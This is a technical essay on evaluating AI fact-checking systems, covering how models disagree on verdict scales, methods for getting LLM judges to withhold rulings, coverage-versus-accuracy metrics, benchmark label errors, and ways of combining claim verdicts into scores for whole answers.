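In May 2026, Jordanov, who runs Lenz, measured how often leading models agree with each other. Five models each judged 1,000 claims that users had recently submitted to Lenz, choosing from "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" and "False". The models did not all give the same verdict on 67% of the claims. On 34%, the verdicts furthest apart were separated by at least two steps on this scale, and on 21% one model answered "True" and another "False".

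Krippendorff's alpha was 0.639, where 1 is perfect agreement. This measure penalises a disagreement more when the verdicts are further apart. The usual advice is to rely on data only when alpha is above 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions when it is between about 0.67 and 0.8. Since the claims had no verified answers, the study can't show which model was right.

The models agreed least on the middle steps. When most of the five models chose "True", the verdict was unanimous 47% of the time, compared with 43% for "False" and 5% for "Misleading". "Mostly True" won a majority on 76 claims but was never unanimous. Some of this difference would appear on any scale, because a middle step has neighbours on both sides and an end step has only one. But the models also differed widely in how often they chose the middle steps. Gemini 3 Pro put about 6% of the claims there, while Claude Opus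 4.7 put about 45% of the same claims there.

The prompt did not define the four labels, allow explanations, or give the models a way to withhold a ruling. Jordanov had tried a fifth option, "Abstain", but some models routinely used it on harder claims while others always gave a verdict. Posting as kostaj in the Hacker News discussion *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, Jordanov said the models seemed to be using the option to avoid hard questions. One commenter replied that removing it coerced the results.

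Another commenter pointed to the claim that Ukraine had attacked Moscow with drones on 18 May 2026. Three of the five models had no web search and could honestly answer only that they couldn't check, but the answers split between true and false.

Jordanov argues that many products produce an answer regardless, so a forced choice shows what their users would receive. That is a fair reason to run the test, but it doesn't justify treating every split as a disagreement about the facts, because two models that guess about something they can't know will often differ. The forced choice also discards the rate of abstention, which a third commenter said some teams use to decide which claims a person should check.

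The second version of *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, August 2026) addressed several of the complaints. It used new claims and newer models, gave every model web search, asked for reasoning, and defined five steps from "True" to "False" with "Mixed" in the middle. The models were still not unanimous on 63% of claims. Verdicts at least two steps apart fell to 23%, and direct clashes between "True" and "False" fell to 3%. Jordanov and colleagues warn against comparing the two versions' numbers, and too much changed at once to tell how much the definitions or the search contributed.

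The second version still had no "Abstain". Jordanov and colleagues argue that a refusal gives users nothing useful, and that models could express doubt through a confidence score from 1 to 10. In principle this measures doubt on a separate scale, as the IPCC does, but the models gave 9 or 10 for 76% of their answers. Alpha was only 0.44 for the confidence scores, compared with 0.77 for the verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 10 for 69% of claims and Claude Fable 5 for 18%, so a 10 from one model doesn't mean the same as a 10 from another.

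The scores were more useful in combination. When at least one model gave a score of 6 or less, the verdicts were two or more steps apart on 54% of claims, compared with 3% when every model gave at least 9. A low score from any of the five models was therefore a good sign that the models disagreed about a claim, though not necessarily that the claim was false.

A separate confidence score also can't help someone who sees only the verdict. Gemini gave 24 answers the minimum score, which the prompt defined as "completely uncertain", yet all 24 had the verdict "True" or "False". Unless the model misread the scale, "unresolved" would have been the better verdict for each.

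### A procedure for choosing a scale

The first step is to name the quantity that the scale measures. A project that needs two quantities should report them separately. A verifier could then return "supported, with a correction: 209 metres, not 212" for one claim and "unresolved, no source found" for another, without ranking the two claims by how close they are to true.

Each grade needs a test that a judge can apply to a claim. A definition like "largely accurate with minor caveats" leaves each judge to decide what is minor. For measurements, "mostly supported" might mean that a reliable source gives a figure within 5% of the one in the claim. A claim of 212 metres would then pass if the source gives 209 and fail if it gives 190. Other kinds of claim need other tests, and if nobody can write a test for a grade, the scale probably shouldn't include it.

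The designer then has to find out whether judges can tell the steps apart. Suppose two people independently label 200 claims. Both choose "mostly supported" for 12 claims, and only one of them chooses it for another 28. If the other person chose "supported" for most of those 28, they can't reliably tell the two steps apart. The designer can rewrite the test for choosing between the steps and try again with new claims, or merge the steps. The verifier needs the same trial, including repeated runs on the same claims, because a model that changes its grade between runs can't tell the steps apart either.

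Even a reliable step is worth keeping only if it changes what someone does. A developer who corrects every "mostly supported" claim and leaves "supported" claims alone has a use for both. If "mostly refuted" and "refuted" claims both get rewritten in the same way, one label is enough. (How readers respond to different scales is a separate question.)

For most checks of AI answers, this procedure will probably lead back to three verdicts, with a reason attached to each unresolved one. The best argument for finer grades is that the same mistake can be more serious for one user than for another. Under the penalties used earlier, a claim about a bridge's history needs a 90% probability of being true and a claim about a medicine's dose needs 99%, so 93% is enough for the first but not the second. A label fixed at 90% would pass both claims, whereas a probability would let each user apply their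 own limit. That works only if the verifier's probabilities are accurate and it gives no number when it has no basis for one, as with the train story.

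## Getting an automated judge to withhold a ruling, and testing that it does

A verifier that has an "unresolved" label may still use it at the wrong times. How well it uses the label depends mainly on its judge, the language model that reads the evidence and chooses the verdict. A judge can make the mistake of ruling when the evidence doesn't settle the claim, or of withholding a ruling when it does. Methods that reduce the first mistake tend to increase the second, so developers need to test for both.

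### A written rule in the prompt

The simplest method is to write the conditions for each verdict into the judge's prompt. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example. The judge may answer "supported" only if the passages establish the whole claim, while one contradicted part is enough for "refuted". "Conflicting evidence" requires passages on both sides of the same point and no later correction or other evidence that resolves the disagreement. In every other case the judge must answer "not enough information". The prompt also forbids filling gaps from memory.

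Suppose a claim states that Ada Morrell designed Ellenby Bridge with a wrought-iron frame, and the only passage available is a survey that confirms the frame but doesn't name the designer. Under this rule, the judge leaves the claim undecided.

Models differ in how literally they apply such a rule. Pavlíček and colleagues tested their rule on 300 AVeriTeC claims, using publicly downloadable models. Each claim came with at least eight passages, some recorded as evidence by AVeriTeC's annotators and others written for other claims. One claim was that two men, whom it named, got eight months in jail after throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but called the men only "the pair". A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters treated the missing names as a minor gap and ruled the claim supported. A Qwen model three times as large withheld a ruling because no passage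 named the men, although the annotators had labelled the claim "supported".

The larger model arguably followed the prompt more closely. But it withheld a ruling on 59 of the 105 claims that the annotators considered supported, so the prompt's standard of proof was stricter than theirs. Listing acceptable inferences in the prompt, such as identifying people by a distinctive event, might bring the two standards closer. Pavlíček and colleagues developed their prompt with the smaller model and did not try one written for the larger model.

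### A limit on stated confidence

A judge can also give a confidence level with each ruling, and a program can change the ruling to "unresolved" if that level is below a set limit. The limit depends on how serious each kind of error is, as in the earlier cost rule.

A confidence limit does little if the judge almost never gives low confidence scores. Chen and colleagues tried a limit of 0.8 on claims about 195 short videos, 59 of which had insufficient evidence. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), withheld a ruling on 30 claims without the limit and on 31 with it. It still ruled on nearly three-quarters of the claims it should have left open. Tuning the limit on part of the data made little difference.

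A model's stated confidence carries some information about whether its verdict is right. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, had language models judge possible answers to medical exam questions. When GPT-5.5 relied on its own knowledge, a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Withholding verdicts below a confidence threshold would therefore remove a larger share of the wrong verdicts than of the right ones, but it would still remove many right ones.

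### A separate test of whether the evidence suffices

Another method is to check whether the evidence is sufficient before asking for a verdict. Chen and colleagues' system ranks the evidence by relevance and shows it to the model one piece at a time. After each piece, the model answers whether the evidence so far is sufficient. If it answers yes with a confidence of at least 0.8, the search stops, and the system removes redundant pieces and prompts the model for a verdict. If the system runs out of evidence first (it uses at most ten pieces), it returns "insufficient" without prompting for a verdict.

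Chen and colleagues compared this with a version that ran the same search but always went on to a verdict. The judge in that version could still answer "insufficient", but did so for only 12 of the 59 claims with insufficient evidence. Adding the separate test raised this to 23. Rulings withheld on claims that had enough evidence also rose, from 24 to 38, so overall accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 54.4%.

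The judge was worst at withholding rulings when it chose its own evidence and ruled in the same reply. It withheld a ruling on only three of the 195 claims. Those three did lack sufficient evidence, but so did 56 others that it ruled on.

A separate sufficiency test fails when the model accepts too little evidence. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, stopped after a single piece of evidence for 60% of the claims, compared with 17% for Claude Sonnet 4, and the test hardly improved Qwen's ability to recognize insufficient evidence. The test did help GPT-5.5. Developers therefore can't assume that a sufficiency test that works with one model will work with another.

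### Agreement among several judges

A verifier can collect several verdicts on the same claim and withhold a ruling when they disagree. This also shows how unstable a single verdict is. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* repeated 293 requests to a judge identically, and 20 verdicts changed.

A simple majority vote doesn't make a judge more cautious. Pavlíček and colleagues asked their 9-billion-parameter judge about each claim five times, reordering the passages each time, and treated a tie as "not enough information". The vote got 196 of the 300 claims right, compared with 186 for a single reading, but it also ruled on more claims, 212 compared with 203. All five readings agreed on only 200 claims, so a developer who required unanimity would leave at least 100 open.

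Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. The larger Qwen judge and a Gemma judge, which come from different developers, were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. In most of these shared mistakes, both judges withheld a ruling unnecessarily. The errors of the two Qwen judges were less similar. Using models from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee independent opinions, and it is better to measure how often their errors coincide.

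### Checking the verdict against the passages

The judge can also label each passage as supporting or contradicting the claim, so that ordinary code can check whether the verdict matches these labels. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* cancels a ruling unless at least one passage is labeled the same way with enough confidence.

This check catches verdicts that contradict the rest of the judge's reply. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge found a passage stating that the holiday honours those contributions, marked it as contradicting the claim, and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. The program detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", although the judge had the complete evidence and had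 reasoned correctly.

The audit found five such cases, and in all five the reasoning was right and the verdict field was wrong. This may be partly because the reply format has the judge write its verdict before its reasons. Taking the verdict from the marked passages would have fixed all five. But in a wider test of ten judges, the verdict and the passages contradicted each other in 27 replies, and the passages were right in only 19 of them. Asking the judge again therefore seems safer than reversing its verdict automatically.

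A check can also cancel sound rulings. In two cases, two passages together proved a claim, but the judge marked each as partial support, so neither counted. Another rule required an extra review of who had said what and when if a claim contained a reporting verb. It cancelled ten rulings, seven of which were right. It also sent "35% of revenue goes to states" for review because the program read "states" as a verb. On 100 AVeriTeC claims, all the rules together lowered the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. Anyone looking only at the final verdicts would have thought the judge was too cautious, so developers should save each verdict before and after such checks.

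Pavlíček and colleagues tested a stricter version that they call a Tribunal. Two models propose quotations for or against a claim, and code confirms that the quotations exist. A third model, the auditor, decides what each quotation shows without seeing which side it came from, and code derives the verdict. With the 9-billion-parameter model in every role, the Tribunal's rulings were slightly more accurate than the single judge's (78% correct against 75%), but it ruled on far fewer of the 300 claims (166 against 203).

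Some of those claims stayed unresolved because the code was too rigid. For a claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the evidence gave three figures between 8% and 11%. A rule rejected the comparison because the claim didn't mention a year.

### Measuring accuracy and coverage together

In an invented example, a verifier checks 100 claims. The evidence settles 80 of them, so a perfect verifier would rule on those and withhold a ruling on the other 20. This verifier states its confidence, and its developer compares two confidence limits for giving a ruling.

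| | Rules at 80% confidence or more | Rules at 95% confidence or more |
|---|---|---|
| Right rulings | 72 | 45 |
| Wrong rulings on claims the evidence settles | 3 | 2 |
| Rulings on claims the evidence leaves open | 15 | 3 |
| Rightly withheld | 5 | 17 |
| Wrongly withheld | 5 | 33 |
| Coverage | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy on ruled claims | 80% (72 of 90) | 90% (45 of 50) |
| Accuracy over all claims | 77% (72 + 5) | 62% (45 + 17) |
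| Brier score | 0.061 | 0.061 |

Coverage is the share of claims on which the verifier rules. Selective accuracy is the share of those rulings that are correct. Accuracy over all claims also counts a withheld ruling as correct when the verifier was right to withhold it.

Raising the limit increases the verifier's accuracy on the claims it rules on, although the verifier is no better at checking claims. It now withholds 40 rulings it made before, 27 of which were right. The 90% figure alone doesn't show that the verifier leaves half the claims open. Accuracy over all claims can also mislead. If the evidence left 60 of the 100 claims open, a verifier that never ruled on anything would score 60%.

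The stricter limit has some value, because a third of the rulings it removes are wrong, compared with a fifth of all rulings. Removing 40 rulings at random would have left accuracy on ruled claims at about 80%. To compare two verifiers fairly, a developer can adjust their limits until both have the same coverage. The best coverage depends on how harmful the errors are.

The Brier score applies to verdicts given as probabilities. It is the average, over all claims, of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). A probability of 0.8 gives a squared difference of 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

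In the example, the Brier score covers only the 80 settled claims, because only they have a known outcome. The verifier gave the right answer a probability of 95% for 45 of them, 80% for 27, 50% for five, 20% for one and 5% for two. The squared gaps between these probabilities and 100% add up to 4.89, and dividing by 80 gives a score of 0.061. The two confident mistakes, at 5%, account for 1.8 of the 4.89. Both columns have the same score because changing the limit doesn't change the probabilities. But if the developer scored only the settled claims on which the verifier ruled, the score would improve from 0.049 to 0.041 simply because the verifier withheld more rulings.

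Pavlíček and colleagues' judges show the same effect with real claims. These results count "conflicting evidence" as a ruling:

| Judge | Coverage | Accuracy on ruled claims | Accuracy over all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 9 billion parameters | 68% | 75% | 62% |
| The same model, vote of five | 71% | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen, 27 billion | 49% | 81% | 52% |
| Gemma, 31 billion | 53% | 76% | 52% |
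| Nemotron, 30 billion | 26% | 72% | 33% |

The larger Qwen model is the best judge by one measure but scores ten points worse than the smaller one on another. Nemotron ruled least often and was the least accurate when it did, so a judge that often withholds a ruling isn't necessarily more accurate when it rules.

### Rulings without the evidence

A correct ruling doesn't prove that the judge relied on the evidence. To test this, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotators' evidence for all 300 claims and left only passages written for other claims, chosen because they shared words with the claim being judged. A judge that followed the prompt should have withheld almost every ruling. The 9-billion-parameter judge still ruled on 43 claims, and the 27-billion-parameter judge on 21.

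Yet 27 of the 43 rulings (63%) matched the annotators' label, whereas answering "refuted" for every claim would match only 35%. Some passages were probably close enough in topic to bear on the claim. The judge may also have remembered the answer, despite being told not to use its memory, since AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so the 43 rulings shouldn't all be counted as errors. Using claims about invented subjects, like Ellenby Bridge, would at least rule out memory.

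Some rulings had no real basis. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one leftover passage traced an unrelated story to a prank website called React 365. The Tribunal's 9-billion-parameter auditor wrongly attributed the vegan claim to that website, and the Tribunal ruled the claim refuted. The code accepted the quotation because it was genuine. A single judge using the same model withheld a ruling.

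Removing the evidence cut the smaller judge's rulings from 203 to 43 and the larger one's from 146 to 21, so both responded to the change. The larger judge did rule less often both with and without evidence. But Pavlíček and colleagues' conclusion that the models differed only in how often they ruled, and didn't distinguish sufficient from insufficient evidence, seems too strong.

An older experiment shows the same problem with empty search results. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, check 697 claims from news stories that it had written on request. For 114 claims the search found nothing, so the prompt introduced the search results and then gave an empty list. GPT-4o withheld a ruling on only 40 of these claims and ruled on the other 74, getting 64 right. But about three-quarters of all the claims were false, so a judge could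 score well on such a test by treating an empty search as a refutation.

Across all 697 claims, adding search reduced the share left without a ruling from 45% to 16%, but raised the share ruled on incorrectly from 4.7% to 13%. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71% over all claims, but fell from 91% to 84% on claims that received a ruling. Irrelevant search results caused 55 of the 92 wrong rulings made with search.

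### Withheld rulings despite complete evidence

In the audit from *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the judge withheld a ruling on 15 claims although it had the complete evidence. In several cases it required an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. For example, when the evidence called a film science fiction, the judge did not reject the claim that it was horror, which is defensible, since a film can be both. In four cases the evidence traced a claim to a satirical or fake news site. The annotators counted that as a refutation, but the judge withheld a ruling because the evidence showed nothing about the event itself. Four other claims needed a further step, such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. A calculator could help with the percentage, but the satirical and fake news cases require deciding whether such a source is enough to refute a claim.

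In the wider comparison, ten judges received the same passages for 215 claims that the annotators had ruled supported or refuted. The judges left between 17 and 82 claims open, and the smallest Qwen model left the fewest. At least seven judges left the same 26 claims open. In this comparison, nobody checked whether the passages were complete, so some of those judges may have been right to withhold a ruling.

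The form of the evidence matters as well. Ranjan and colleagues had each model judge every option of a multiple-choice question separately as true, false or unknown. In one condition the model used its own knowledge. In the other it received a chain of reasoning based on a database of medical facts and could use nothing else. These are the results in per cent:

| Model and evidence | Accuracy without "unknown" | Accuracy with "unknown" | Accuracy on ruled options | Coverage |
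|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, own knowledge | 88.9 | 87.8 | 89.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.5, supplied reasoning | 95.6 | 92.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, own knowledge | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 99.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, supplied reasoning | 93.7 | 90.6 | 94.0 | 96.4 |

Both models answered "unknown" more often with the supplied reasoning, and Ranjan and colleagues conclude that it made them withhold more selectively. The table gives some reason to doubt this for GPT-5.5. Every option is either right or wrong, so the second column counts each "unknown" as an error. With supplied reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered "unknown" for 3.2% of options, and its accuracy was 2.7 points lower than when it had to rule. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it could have judged about five in six of those "unknown" options correctly. The same calculation gives about half when GPT-5.5 relied on its own knowledge, so it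 withheld more selectively without the supplied reasoning.

A verifier can also use an "unknown" to decide where to look further. In a second experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote its own reasoning first and then answered "unknown" for 95 options. The system looked up definitions for them in a medical dictionary and asked again, and GPT-5.5 got 64 right. On a sample of 100 questions, asking again without the definitions corrected only one option. The prompt for the second attempt also revealed that exactly one option per question was correct, a hint that a fact-checker wouldn't have.

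### Errors in the test labels

All these results treat the test labels as correct, but some labels are wrong or debatable. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* took 65 claims labeled "not enough information" and checked them twice, first against small collections of about 50 passages and then against all of Wikipedia. With the small collections, which held nothing on the subject of 39 of the claims, the system's verdict matched the label on 49. With all of Wikipedia it matched on 14, and the system ruled on nearly all the others. It may have ruled too readily or found evidence that the annotators missed, but nobody checked which.

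The annotators did miss some evidence elsewhere in FEVER. The re-check by Kolli and colleagues found sufficient evidence for many claims labelled "not enough information", though the two people who judged that evidence often disagreed (kappa 0.385). A judge that ruled on those claims would lose points under FEVER's labels, even where a careful person would also have ruled.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 test sets. Each example pairs a statement with a document, and the label records whether the document supports the statement. Four language models judged every example, and other models reviewed the reasoning wherever a verdict differed from the label. That left 344 examples, and two people examined each one. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all examples) and 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%). The true numbers could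 be higher, because nobody examined the examples on which the models agreed with the label.

The ambiguous examples often involved small mismatches. The document might give only a person's surname where the statement gives the full name, or 1,000.3 where the statement gives 1,000. Others depended on outside knowledge, such as whether the reader knew that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the verifiers. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine. The review method may have contributed to the drop. People reviewed only the labels that conflicted with the output of large general-purpose models, so the corrections would help similar models most. Seo and colleagues left the four models used to flag examples out of the ranking, but models that resemble those four would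 still have an advantage.

Removing ambiguous examples makes sense for a test with two labels. For a verifier with three verdicts, withholding a ruling is the right answer to some of these examples, so a test without them can't show whether the verifier withholds one when it should. Developers could keep them as a separate group and report how often the verifier rules on them.

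## Combining claim verdicts into a verdict on a whole answer

The Ellenby Bridge answer has six supported claims, one refuted and three unresolved. A developer who wants a single score has to decide how to count the unresolved claims. The score is 6 out of 10 if they count as wrong, 6 out of 7 if they are left out, and 9 out of 10 if only refuted claims count against the answer.

Two more invented answers show what these conventions hide:

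| Answer | Supported / refuted / unresolved | Unresolved counts as wrong | Unresolved left out | Only refuted counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellenby Bridge | 6 / 1 / 3 | 60% | 86% | 90% |
| Answer B | 6 / 4 / 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer C | 1 / 0 / 9 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Counting unresolved claims as wrong gives the Ellenby answer the same score as answer B, although the evidence contradicts four of B's claims and only one of Ellenby's. The other two conventions give these answers different scores, but they also give a perfect score to answer C, which has a source for only one claim in ten.

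### What FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore count

Most current scores for long answers go back to three tools from 2023 and 2024: FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call them the standard, and *Only Say What You Know* uses VeriScore as its main measure. (Some developers also use these scores as training rewards.)

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims, so the Ellenby answer gets 6 out of 10. This method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. None of these assumptions holds for the Ellenby answer, because claim 10 is too vague to settle, the date of the opening matters more than where Ada Morrell made a sketch, and the records for claim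 9 conflict. *FActScore* tested only biographies, checked against Wikipedia, because the assumptions mostly hold there.

FActScore's "not supported" label covers very different problems. In a sample of 30 claims with this label from the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI, 13 directly contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven looked wrong only in the context of the whole page, often because the page didn't mention something it would have mentioned if the claim were true. Five were subjective, and three were annotators' mistakes.

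SAFE, which Jerry Wei and others published in 2024, checks claims against Google Search. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which uses a modified version, lists its labels as supported, irrelevant and unsupported. The score excludes irrelevant claims, but a claim on which the search finds nothing counts as unsupported. All ten Ellenby claims are about the bridge, so none is excluded and the score is again 6 out of 10. The relevance check can remove relevant claims by mistake. When Song and colleagues ran it on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

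FActScore's annotators could also mark claims as irrelevant, but those claims still count in the score's denominator. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%.

VeriScore skips uncheckable claims and merges refuted claims with unresolved ones, so it would probably drop claim 10 and report 6 out of 9. This means none of the three tools reports 6 out of 7 or 9 out of 10. OpenAI's count of factual errors, described earlier, is closer to the method that gives 9 out of 10.

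SAFE and VeriScore also adjust for length, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by stating one safe fact. They set a target number of supported claims, K. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, give the formula, where P is the share of claims that are supported and R is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1:

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

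The choice of K can affect the score more than unsupported claims do. *CWF* (2026) follows SAFE and uses K = 64. At that K, the Ellenby answer scores 0.16, and deleting its four unsupported claims would raise the score only to 0.17. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in all the answers it compares. If that median were nine, the Ellenby answer would score 0.67, and deleting its three unsupported claims would raise the score to 0.80.

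A compromise is to penalize unresolved claims less than errors. In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count an undecidable claim as half an error, a weight they chose after manual analysis. They divide the total by the square root of the number of claims, so that correct statements dilute the errors in a long answer less than they would if the total were divided by the number of claims. The Ellenby answer gets 2.5 / √10, or 0.79, where lower is better. An answer twice as long with the same proportions would get 1.12.

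### Kleene's rules for "and" and "or"

A score measures how much of an answer holds up. Sometimes a developer needs a verdict on the answer as a whole, for example to decide whether to publish it unchanged. If the answer counts as right only when every claim in it is right, its claims are joined by "and". The logician Stephen Kleene's rules for three values give the result for any two claims:

| And | Supported | Unresolved | Refuted |
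|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | Supported | Unresolved | Refuted |
| **Unresolved** | Unresolved | Unresolved | Refuted |
| **Refuted** | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |

| Or | Supported | Unresolved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| **Unresolved** | Supported | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| **Refuted** | Supported | Unresolved | Refuted |

For more than two claims, the verifier applies the table repeatedly, and the order makes no difference. The Ellenby answer is refuted as a whole, because claim 7 is refuted and no discovery about the other claims could repair that. Without claim 7, six supported and three unresolved claims remain, and the whole becomes unresolved. (Belnap's four values give an odd result here: "neither" and "both", joined by "and", come out false.)

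"Or" is rarer in AI answers. Suppose an answer says that the bridge has appeared on a stamp or a banknote. If the verifier finds evidence of the stamp but nothing about a banknote, the statement is supported.

Kleene also described a weaker set of rules, in which any unresolved part leaves the whole unresolved. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* uses these rules. They seem a poor choice for checking answers, because a single unresolved claim would prevent the verifier from rejecting an answer that contains a known error.

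*DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trains a model to verify a claim by asking and answering smaller questions about it. During training, a second model reads only the answers and follows the same rule as Kleene's "and". The claim is supported if the answers confirm every part, refuted if they contradict any part, and otherwise lacks enough information. One test claim was that both the Tantalus monkey and the vervet monkey live in Ethiopia and West Africa. The trained model found nothing about the vervet's range and answered "I don't know". It then found that Ethiopia was missing from the countries listed for the Tantalus monkey, and refuted the whole claim.

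The combination follows Kleene's table, but the "refuted" verdict on one part is less well supported than it seems. According to the evidence, the monkey's range "includes" those countries, so the list may be incomplete. The verdict matched the dataset's label, but a mistake of this kind would matter because one wrong "refuted" is enough to refute a whole answer. If a verifier wrongly refutes 2% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 18% of ten-claim answers that are entirely true.

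The trained model must also answer "supported" or "refuted", so it has no accurate verdict for a claim with one part confirmed and another unresolved. Roy Dipta and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a third verdict to be easy to add.

*TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a fake-news detector that handles "or", "not" and "if" as well. A language model writes a formula that combines the claims, and a program evaluates it, treating uncertain claims as unknown. If the program can't parse the formula, it takes a majority vote of the claim verdicts. A formatting error could therefore change the verdict on the Ellenby answer from refuted to supported, since six of its ten claims are supported. It would be safer to return "unresolved" when the formula can't be parsed.

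### Combining probabilities

If a verifier gives probabilities, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply them. Ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true have a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, of all being true. The answer as a whole therefore misses the 90% threshold used earlier for the history of a bridge, even though each claim passes it. The answer would pass only if every claim were about 99% likely to be true. The ChatGPT biographies in the FActScore study had 35 claims on average, and if each claim were 95% likely to be true, only about one in six biographies of that length would be free of errors.

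Multiplying the claims' probabilities gives the chance that they are all true only if the claims are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Without that assumption, ten claims that are each 95% likely to be true have anywhere from a 50% to a 95% chance of all being true. The chance is 50% if no two errors ever occur in the same answer, and 95% if the claims are always all right or all wrong.

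Claims in one answer are seldom independent. If the chatbot confused Ellenby Bridge with another bridge, it probably got the length, designer and opening date wrong together. Accuracy also varies by subject. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Suppose a model has these two accuracy rates and writes half of its ten-claim answers about each group. Its average claim is right 48% of the time, and multiplying that rate across ten claims would suggest that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is entirely right. In fact about one in 20 would be, nearly all of them about the best-known people.

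Some evidence suggests that errors don't spread far within an answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims, and almost none between claims further apart. When they put a false detail into the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies and let the model continue, the later sentences were about as accurate as they were without it. But their correlation compares each claim with the average for its own answer, so it can't show whether some answers are worse throughout. The findings are therefore evidence against errors leading to further errors, but they don't establish that claims are independent.

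Verdicts can also depend on each other because they share evidence. In the Ellenby example, the verdicts on the frame, the length and the longest-bridge claim all rely on the engineering survey. If the survey turns out to describe another bridge, all three need to be checked again. Overlapping claims cause a similar problem. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one statement into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Multiplying their probabilities would penalize the answer several times for the same doubt.

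FactReasoner handles shared evidence by putting all the claims and passages into one probability model. In one example, a claim has a probability of 0.32 when one passage supports it and a stronger passage contradicts it. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59. The final score counts every claim above 0.5 as supported, so this claim changes from unsupported to supported, although "unresolved" would describe the evidence better in both cases.

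Marinescu and colleagues also propose scoring the whole answer by averaging −p log p over its claims, where p is the probability that a claim is true. A score near zero is meant to indicate a truthful answer. But −p log p is zero when p is 1 and also approaches zero as p does, so a completely false answer gets the same score as a completely true one. This contradicts their statement that the score becomes infinite when every claim is certainly false.

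A developer without a joint model can directly estimate the chance that a whole answer is free of errors by checking a sample of answers and counting how many have none. Grouping the sample by subject and length would make it easier to see whether some kinds of answers have errors more often than others.

### Counts, with the important claims marked

For a single answer, the counts are more useful than any of these scores. "Six supported, one refuted, three unresolved" takes little more space than "60%", and readers can use it to calculate whichever score they prefer. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports supported, unsupported and contradicted claims separately because the breakdown is more informative.

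Counts still treat all claims as equal. Suppose someone asks whether they can drive across Ellenby Bridge, and the answer wrongly says it is open to cars but gets nine historical details right. It has the same counts as an answer that is right about the cars but wrong about one of the details. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested this on 6,733 queries and found that existing scores were insensitive to small changes that falsified or removed key information in the answers.

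Wanner and colleagues propose scores that weight claims by relevance and importance. Weights help when comparing many answers, but someone has to decide whether the claim about cars is worth three historical details or 30. For a single answer, it is simpler to mark the claims that would change what the user does or concludes, and report their verdicts separately. The developer should mark these claims before seeing the verdicts, to avoid dismissing a claim as unimportant because it was refuted.

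Neither counts nor marks show what an answer leaves out. Min, Krishna and colleagues give the example of an accurate short biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she became queen.

### When systems have to be ranked

Counts of refuted and unresolved claims don't always rank systems. Suppose that, per 100 claims, model X has 4 refuted and 26 unresolved, while model Y has 10 refuted and 16 unresolved. X has fewer known errors, but Y has more supported claims. Choosing between them requires deciding how bad an unresolved claim is compared with a refuted one, and a single score makes that decision explicit. If an unresolved claim counts as half an error, X is better, with 17 errors to Y's 18. If it counts as a full error, Y is better, with 26 errors to X's 30. The two tie when an unresolved claim counts as 0.6 of an error.

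Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared two Llama 3.1 models and found that the larger one had a smaller share of supported claims, but also fewer contradicted claims. The larger model used more words such as "solid" and "well-known", which left more of its claims undecidable. A score that counted only contradicted claims would have ranked the larger model higher.

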